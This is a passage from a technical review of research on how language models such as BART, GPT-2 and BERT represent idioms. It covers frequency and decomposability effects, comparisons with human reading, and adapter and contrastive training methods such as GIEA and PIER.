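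Averaged over training, sentences were closer to their paraphrases if the idiom was more frequent, more predictable or more decomposable, as one would expect. An increase of one standard deviation in decomposability raised the similarity by 0.0099, while the same increase in surprisal, which measures how unpredictable the idiom is, lowered it by 0.0065. Both changes are small compared with the average similarity, which is above 0.9.

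The coefficients reported by Mi and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that all three effects weakened during training and that the effect of decomposability weakened most. For each standard deviation of training progress, the effect of decomposability shrank by 0.0010 and the effect of frequency by 0.0008, but the effect of surprisal grew by 0.0007. The average effect of frequency was about 0.0085, a little smaller than the effect of decomposability. Relative to their average size, both shrank by about a tenth, so there's little sign that decomposability has a special role early in training, and most of its effect remained at the end.

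The measure of decomposability is also doubtful. It correlates only weakly with human ratings, and it contradicts the paper's own examples. A higher score should mean more decomposable, but "rule of thumb" scores 0.210 and "food for thought" scores 0.032, even though the paper presents "rule of thumb" as the less decomposable of the two. People also often disagree about decomposability. In a 1994 study that Mi and colleagues cite, fewer than half of the idioms got consistent judgements.

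Across 90 idioms, human ratings of decomposability didn't predict how many grammatical forms an idiom takes in real texts, although more decomposable idioms were expected to be more flexible. The models' scores were weakly related to flexibility in the opposite direction, and unrelated to it for idioms built around a verb. These results make it less likely that decomposability separates the idioms a model can learn easily from those it can't.

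### How people process idioms and frequent phrases

Psychologists use several measures that resemble the ones in these model studies. *A Survey of Idiom Datasets for Psycholinguistic and Computational Research* (2025) explains that familiarity should mean how often a person has met an expression, but nobody can count that, so researchers ask people to estimate it. To measure predictability, they ask people to fill in an idiom's missing last word, much as Kim and colleagues did with models.

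*Are Frequent Phrases Directly Retrieved like Idioms?* (Rambelli, Chersoni and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people and models process idioms differently from equally common literal phrases, as they should if idioms are hard because they are non-compositional. The study used 48 sets of three phrases, each with an idiom ("spill the beans"), a literal phrase of similar frequency ("spill the milk") and a rare literal phrase ("spill the rice"). Ninety people read sentences containing these phrases one word at a time. They read the last word of idioms about as quickly as that of frequent literal phrases, and the last word of rare phrases slightly more slowly.

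For the language models, the researchers calculated the surprisal of the same word, −log P(word | context), which is lower when the model assigns the word a higher probability.

| Model | Idiom | Frequent literal phrase | Rare literal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 5.4 | 6.4 | 12.7 |
| GPT-2 medium | 4.6 | 6.7 | 12.2 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.4 | 4.5 | 8.0 |
| Small recurrent network | 11.8 | 11.7 | 14.1 |

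GPT-2 small and the small recurrent network (an older design without self-attention) matched the human pattern, with no significant difference between idioms and frequent literal phrases. For the three larger GPT-2 models, the idioms were significantly easier to predict than the frequent phrases. BERT showed no differences, but its surprisal was above 20 for all three kinds of phrase. Picking at random from its 30,000 tokens would give at most 15, so the scoring method probably didn't suit BERT.

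Frequency seems to matter more than compositionality, at least for predicting words. The evidence from people is fairly thin. The differences from rare phrases were only just significant (p = 0.03 and 0.05), and the lack of a difference between the other two kinds of phrase doesn't prove that people process them alike. The models' surprisal did not correlate with reading times for individual phrases.

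*To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) suggests that larger models depart from the human pattern because they probably store many more idioms than any one person knows, from many dialects and registers, and so predict the later words of idioms better than people do. This is a hypothesis, but the GPT-2 results fit it. Memorising so many fixed phrases would be hard to reconcile with a bias towards composing everything from its parts.

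### Explaining an idiom and having a good vector for it

A model's answers about an idiom don't show how good its vector for that idiom is. Zeng and Bhat asked GPT-3 questions but measured BART's vectors, so neither result can confirm the other. A generative model can also explain an idiom even if its vector for the idiom isn't close to those of the idiom's synonyms. Kim and colleagues took their English definitions from Wiktionary, and models have probably seen many such dictionary entries in training. A model may therefore be able to continue "kick the bucket means" with "to die" even if its averaged vector for the phrase mostly reflects the literal meaning.

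Even among behavioural tests, doing well on one doesn't guarantee doing well on another. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how well sentences conveyed the meaning of Korean and Turkish idioms that smaller models had got wrong. For sentences that those models had written to illustrate an idiom, GPT-4o's ratings correlated at only 0.13 with human ratings. The correlation rose to 0.78 when the researchers supplied the idiom's definition, so GPT-4o could apparently judge the sentences well enough when given the definition. In the Bangla study, Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best at choosing meanings, but Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, was among the best at paraphrasing sentences that contained idioms.

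*Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) compared how 211 students and several models rated 240 sentences, including idioms, sarcasm and slang. Each sentence came with 40 questions, such as whether it was sarcastic or concerning, which people and models answered on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers first correlated people's average ratings with the models'. Then they treated the 40 answers for each sentence as a vector, calculated the distance between every pair of sentences, and checked whether the pairs that were far apart for people were also far apart for the model.

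GPT-4's overall correlation with people was 0.76 on the direct ratings and 0.64 on the distances. In the newer Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 models, the direct ratings of idiomatic sentences correlated well with people's (0.76 to 0.79), but the distances still matched relatively weakly. Bollepally and colleagues conclude that similar answers can come from different representations, and that larger models don't consistently eliminate the difference.

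However, these vectors consist of the models' answers, so they can't show how a model represents an idiom internally. Some of the questions, such as "Is this relevant to you?", also make little sense for a language model. The idioms were very common, like "a piece of cake" and "break a leg", and GPT-4 and the newer Gemma models can almost certainly interpret them correctly. A model could therefore interpret all of them correctly and still give different answers from a group of students about which ones are funny, loud or sentimental.

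## Can training give idioms better vectors?

Researchers can give idioms much better vectors by training a model on sentences that contain them, if they also supply a definition or paraphrase of each idiom. Zeng and Bhat did this for BART without changing its tokeniser or self-attention. For idioms outside the training data, there is much stronger evidence that models learn to recognise a phrase as idiomatic than that they learn to represent its meaning.

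### How GIEA works

Zeng and Bhat called their method GIEA, for Generation of Idiom Embedding with Adapter. An adapter is a set of small extra layers placed between a model's existing ones. They froze all of BART's parameters, so training could change only the adapter. The training text was about 60 MB, compared with 160 GB for BART's original training, and consisted mainly of about 25,000 MAGPIE sentences that use an idiom figuratively.

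The training has four parts.

1. In half of the sentences, a single blank replaces the whole idiom. The model has to restore the sentence, so it must work out the idiom from the context.
2. In the other half, the idiom stays and the blank covers a run of other words, three on average. If the blank covers "so tired" in a sentence where someone hits the sack, the model has to use the idiom to predict the context. The length is random, and about 5% of the time it is zero, so the model only has to copy the sentence.
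3. Each idiom also gets four sentences such as "When people say hit the sack, they mean …", in which the model fills in the dictionary definition.
4. MPNet, the sentence model from the clustering test, turns the definition into a vector. Training increases the cosine similarity between this vector and the idiom's own vector, which is the average of BART's final-layer vectors over the idiom's tokens.

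The total loss gives equal weight to restoring the text and to matching the definition:

L = L_restore + L_definition.

After training, the nearest neighbours of "see red" were "go spare", "fly off the handle" and "do someone's head in". In BART, they had included "see the light" and "see stars". Homogeneity in the clustering test rose from 0.45 to 0.65, close to the 0.68 for the definitions themselves.

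Exact span detection also improved, from 51% to 76%. In this task, a small classifier uses the model's vectors to label every word in a sentence as idiomatic or literal, and a sentence counts as correct only if every label is right. Labelling every word literal would score 22%. Accuracy at telling literal from idiomatic uses did not improve (93.7% before, 93.3% after).

The clustering result is less impressive than it looks because the test closely resembles the training. The test used new sentences but the same idioms, which the model had already been trained to match to their definitions. A high score therefore mostly means that the adapter can reproduce a definition vector in a new sentence. Even so, on average only about half of an idiom's three nearest neighbours belonged to its meaning group, and for groups such as "persevere" the share was below a fifth.

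### Which parts of the training matter

Zeng and Bhat also trained versions with some of the parts missing.

| Version | Homogeneity | Exact span detection |
|---|---|---|
| BART, unchanged | 0.455 | 50.8% |
| Restore the idiom | 0.460 | 55.1% |
| Restore the idiom and the context | 0.448 | 60.3% |
| Restore the idiom, match the definition | 0.436 | 55.0% |
| Restore the idiom, copy the sentence, match the definition | 0.591 | 76.4% |
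| Restore the idiom and the context, match the definition | 0.645 | 76.0% |
| All of BART retrained, without matching the definition | 0.466 | 61.5% |

Training the model to match the definition didn't help when its only other task was restoring a hidden idiom. It helped when the model was also trained to copy sentences or restore their context. This is probably because BART's encoder never receives the idiom if a blank always covers it, so the encoder's part of the adapter can't learn from restoring the text. In the clustering test, the encoder always receives the idiom.

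Training on the definitions as text was not enough either. The fully retrained BART was trained to fill in the definition sentences, but its homogeneity barely changed. This fits the idea that a model can learn to state an idiom's meaning without the average of the idiom's token vectors reflecting it. The result doesn't prove this, because Zeng and Bhat don't report how well that version could complete the definitions.

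The gain in span detection seems to have little to do with meaning. When the definition vectors came from BART instead of MPNet, homogeneity reached only 0.467, but span detection was still 74.6%. Perhaps pulling an idiom's tokens towards any definition vector separates them from the surrounding words, which would make the idiom's boundaries easy to find.

GIEA's success is some evidence against the claim that transformers cannot represent idiomatic meaning. An adapter works on each token position separately, so information can pass between "see" and "red" only through BART's original attention matrices. Those matrices evidently didn't prevent the model from producing a vector close to the idiom's definition.

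But GIEA was trained only on figurative sentences, so it could have attached the meaning "die" to every occurrence of "bucket" without being penalised. A stricter test is whether a model gives the same phrase different vectors in literal and figurative sentences.

### PIER and the literal uses

GIEA fails that test. For 235 expressions that appear both literally and idiomatically in the test sentences, the average similarity between the literal and idiomatic vectors was 0.82, higher than BART's 0.75. *Unified Representation for Non-compositional and Compositional Expressions* (Zeng and Bhat, 2023) addresses this with PIER, a model that combines BART and GIEA and learns when to use each.

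Both components stay frozen. At each layer, every token has one vector from BART, b, and another from GIEA's adapter, g. A new trainable layer compares them and mixes them. In simplified form,

output = α Vb + (1 − α) Vg,

where V is a learned matrix and α is a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on the token and its context. The mixture then goes into BART's next layer. Ideally, α would be high for valuables locked "behind closed doors" and low for deals made there.

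In a figurative sentence, the training losses move the phrase's vector towards the MPNet vector of its definition and away from BART's ordinary vector for the phrase. In a literal sentence, they do the opposite. PIER also has to complete two kinds of prompt added to the end of the sentence. In one, it fills in whether "see red" is idiomatic or literal there, and in the other, it fills in what the phrase means. If the use is literal, the correct meaning is the phrase itself.

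The table shows the final version, which has five wordings of each prompt.

| Measure | BART | GIEA | PIER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homogeneity of idiomatic vectors | 0.455 | 0.645 | 0.610 |
| Similarity of literal and idiomatic vectors | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| Accuracy, literal or idiomatic | 93.7% | 93.3% | 96.4% |
| Exact span detection | 50.8% | 76.0% | 79.3% |
| Accuracy, sentiment of a sentence | 92.3% | 91.2% | 92.8% |
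| Accuracy, recognising paraphrases | 92.3% | 91.0% | 91.2% |

PIER has slightly lower homogeneity than GIEA, but it separates literal and idiomatic uses. Averaging BART's and GIEA's vectors would have kept homogeneity at 0.615, but the literal and idiomatic vectors would have had a similarity of 0.80. The mixing layers alone don't separate the two uses either. When trained only on a copying task, they produced a similarity of 0.85 and a homogeneity of 0.43.

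This mostly rules out the simpler explanation that the GIEA result left open, since PIER can't just attach one meaning to "bucket". But the drop to 0.32 exaggerates how well PIER distinguishes meanings. The targets for the two uses come from different models, BART and MPNet, and there is no reason for vectors from separately trained models to point the same way. PIER could therefore push the two uses far apart just by detecting whether a sentence was literal or figurative, even if the two meanings were closely related.

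Training also needs examples of both figurative and literal uses. The similarity stayed above 0.7 for 60 of the 235 expressions, and for 44 of those the training sentences were almost all figurative or almost all literal.

Zeng and Bhat used the tasks in the last two rows of the table to check whether better idiom vectors make the model worse at ordinary language. The scores differ from BART's by about one percentage point or less. That is reassuring, but they trained a further adapter on top of each model for these tasks, with over 50,000 examples per task, and this could have repaired some damage. The tasks also don't measure the vectors of ordinary phrases. The closest evidence comes from span detection in sentences that use an expression literally, where PIER labelled 85.8% perfectly and GIEA only 71.8%.

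### A competition on idiom similarity

GIEA and PIER both need a dictionary definition for each idiom. Another approach trains on pairs of sentences, using the similarity test from *AStitchInLanguageModels*. *SemEval-2022 Task 2* (Tayyar Madabushi, Gow-Smith and colleagues, 2022) turned this test into a competition. In the test, a sentence about becoming a "guinea pig" should match the version with "test subject", and both should be equally similar to the version with "pig".

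The competition's test set had new expressions, 50 each in English, Portuguese and Galician. It also included ordinary sentence pairs, so that a model couldn't do well by giving every pair a high similarity score. Among the systems trained on examples of this kind, the highest rank correlation with the targets on the idiom part was 0.43.

He, Scarton and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Idiomatic Representation in Multiple Languages via an Adaptive Contrastive Triplet Loss*, raised that to 0.55. A triplet consists of an anchor a, a positive example p with the same meaning, and a negative example n with a different meaning. The loss is

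L = max(0, sim(a, n) − sim(a, p) + m),

where the margin m is 0.3. (The paper writes the formula with distances but then defines distance as cosine similarity, which would reverse its effect. This version matches the paper's stated aim.)

One of their sentences describes a trading app that lets the "small fry" get together and "crush the big boys". The positive replaces the idiom with "insignificant", and one of the negatives replaces it with "little kid". If the sentence had a similarity of 0.70 to the positive and 0.85 to the negative (invented numbers), the loss would be 0.85 − 0.70 + 0.3 = 0.45, so training would pull the right paraphrase closer and push the wrong one away. If the similarities then reached 0.90 and 0.50, the sum would be negative, so the loss would be 0 and the triplet would no longer change the model.

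The idiom sentence and its correct paraphrase can swap roles as anchor and positive, so each wrong paraphrase yields two triplets. A "miner" then selects the triplets that still fall short of a second margin. This keeps training focused on hard cases like "little kid", since an unrelated sentence about baseball is usually far enough away already.

He and colleagues argue that using both anchors makes the idiom sentence and its paraphrase equally similar to the wrong version, as the competition requires, but the loss doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the idiom sentence and its paraphrase have a similarity of 0.9, and the wrong version has a similarity of 0.2 to one and 0.55 to the other. Both triplets then have a loss of 0, even though the wrong version is much more similar to one sentence than to the other. Judging by the correlations for three starting models, the training still seems to work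 in practice.

| Starting model | Idiom pairs, before → after | Ordinary pairs, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.184 → 0.454 | 0.626 → 0.622 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, large | 0.138 → 0.484 | 0.284 → 0.465 |
| Multilingual MPNet, trained on paraphrases | 0.225 → 0.548 | 0.838 → 0.716 |

The model that scored best on idioms also got clearly worse on ordinary sentences, but most of that drop came late in training, when its idiom score was improving little. After 8 passes through the training data, it scored 0.499 on idioms and still scored 0.785 on ordinary pairs. The remaining 17 passes raised its idiom score by 0.05 and lowered its score on ordinary pairs by another 0.07. The other two models got only slightly worse on ordinary pairs or improved, probably because they hadn't been good at sentence similarity to begin with.

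It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the loss itself. He and colleagues wrote each idiom as a single unit ("IDsmallfryID"), which hides the misleading literal words but requires someone to find the idioms beforehand. In *AStitchInLanguageModels*, replacing compounds with nearly meaningless tokens was enough to raise BERT's score considerably. Repeating the triplet training with idioms left as ordinary words would separate the effect of the loss from the effect of hiding the words.

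### Idioms outside the training data

Zeng and Bhat see no practical way to extend GIEA to idioms it wasn't trained on. They argue that each idiom has its own history and its own link between words and meaning, so a model has to learn idioms one by one. They say much the same about PIER, though they add that it might infer the meaning of a decomposable idiom or use a meaning that BART has already learned.

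The triplet results are a weak counterexample. He and colleagues suggest that their models learned general properties of idioms instead of memorising a list, but the 4,840 training sentences they report using include examples of the test expressions. The competition's organisers had released up to two examples for each expression, one idiomatic and one literal. Galician, where the model scored 0.515, had no other training data. The large gain from fine-tuning in *AStitchInLanguageModels* has the same weakness, because Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues also included a few examples of the test idioms in the training data.

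A handful of example sentences may be a reasonable compromise for new idioms. Phelps (2022), in *drsphelps at SemEval-2022 Task 2*, gave each idiom its own token and used BERTRAM to build the token's vector from a few sentences, with no definition. Without training on idiom similarity, this system scored 0.40 on the idiom pairs, compared with 0.23 for the organisers' baseline, whose idiom tokens had random vectors. Someone still has to collect the sentences, but that is easier than writing correct and incorrect paraphrases.

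For idioms with no training examples, the clearest evidence is about detection. Miletić and Schulte im Walde describe a multilingual BERT that distinguished idiomatic from literal uses with 83.8% accuracy for expressions in its training data and 74.3% for new ones. It reached 72.4% on Russian after training only on English. In the competition's detection task, the best score was 0.94 when systems had an example or two of each expression and 0.89 when they had none. Different methods did best in the two conditions, possibly because systems can memorise expressions they have examples of, but for new ones must detect that a phrase doesn't fit its context.

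Finding an unfamiliar idiom's exact boundaries is harder. *Span Modeling for Idiomaticity and Figurative Language Detection with Span Contrastive Loss* (Matheny, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) reports that the best earlier systems on MAGPIE got 93% of sentences right when the data was split randomly and 70% when the idioms were new to the model.

Their own method also uses contrastive training, but to pull the vectors of all idiomatic phrases towards one another and push them away from those of literal phrases, with extra weight on the most confusing ones. In their example, the figurative "saw the light" should move away from a literal "saw the light" and towards "jump through hoops". The two idioms mean quite different things, so this training could improve idiom detection while making the vectors worse at representing meaning.

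Even for detection, the benefit hardly carried over to other data. A BERT model trained on MAGPIE labelled an average of 45.8% of sentences perfectly across six datasets without the new loss, and 46.8% with it. Some of those datasets were a poor fit, since one is half Portuguese and two came from different tasks.

Fine-tuning in *IdioLink* helped with new idioms, but this could be because the model got better at separating literal from figurative uses. A study in Miletić and Schulte im Walde's survey gives somewhat stronger evidence that training can help models with the meaning of new idioms. Models had to judge whether a continuation made sense after a story that ended in an idiom or a simile. The best model without training on the task was right 67.7% of the time on unseen idioms, and a fine-tuned model reached 82.0%. Telling the model what the idiom's individual words literally mean added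 1.5 points. However, models may have been able to infer much of the answer from the story, and the task tests their choices rather than their vectors.

Zeng and Bhat's argument is sound for an opaque idiom that appears nowhere in a model's training data. But an idiom missing from the fine-tuning data usually appears in the pretraining data. Recent models can already explain most common idioms, so fine-tuning on a few hundred might be enough to train them to express the meanings of other idioms in their vectors too. BART, a much smaller and older model, may have had too little knowledge of idioms for this to work.

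A direct test would train a GIEA-style adapter on a recent model with half of the idioms, then run the clustering test on the other half. If the second half also clustered by meaning, the model must have learned those meanings in pretraining, and the adapter would only have made them visible in the averaged vectors.
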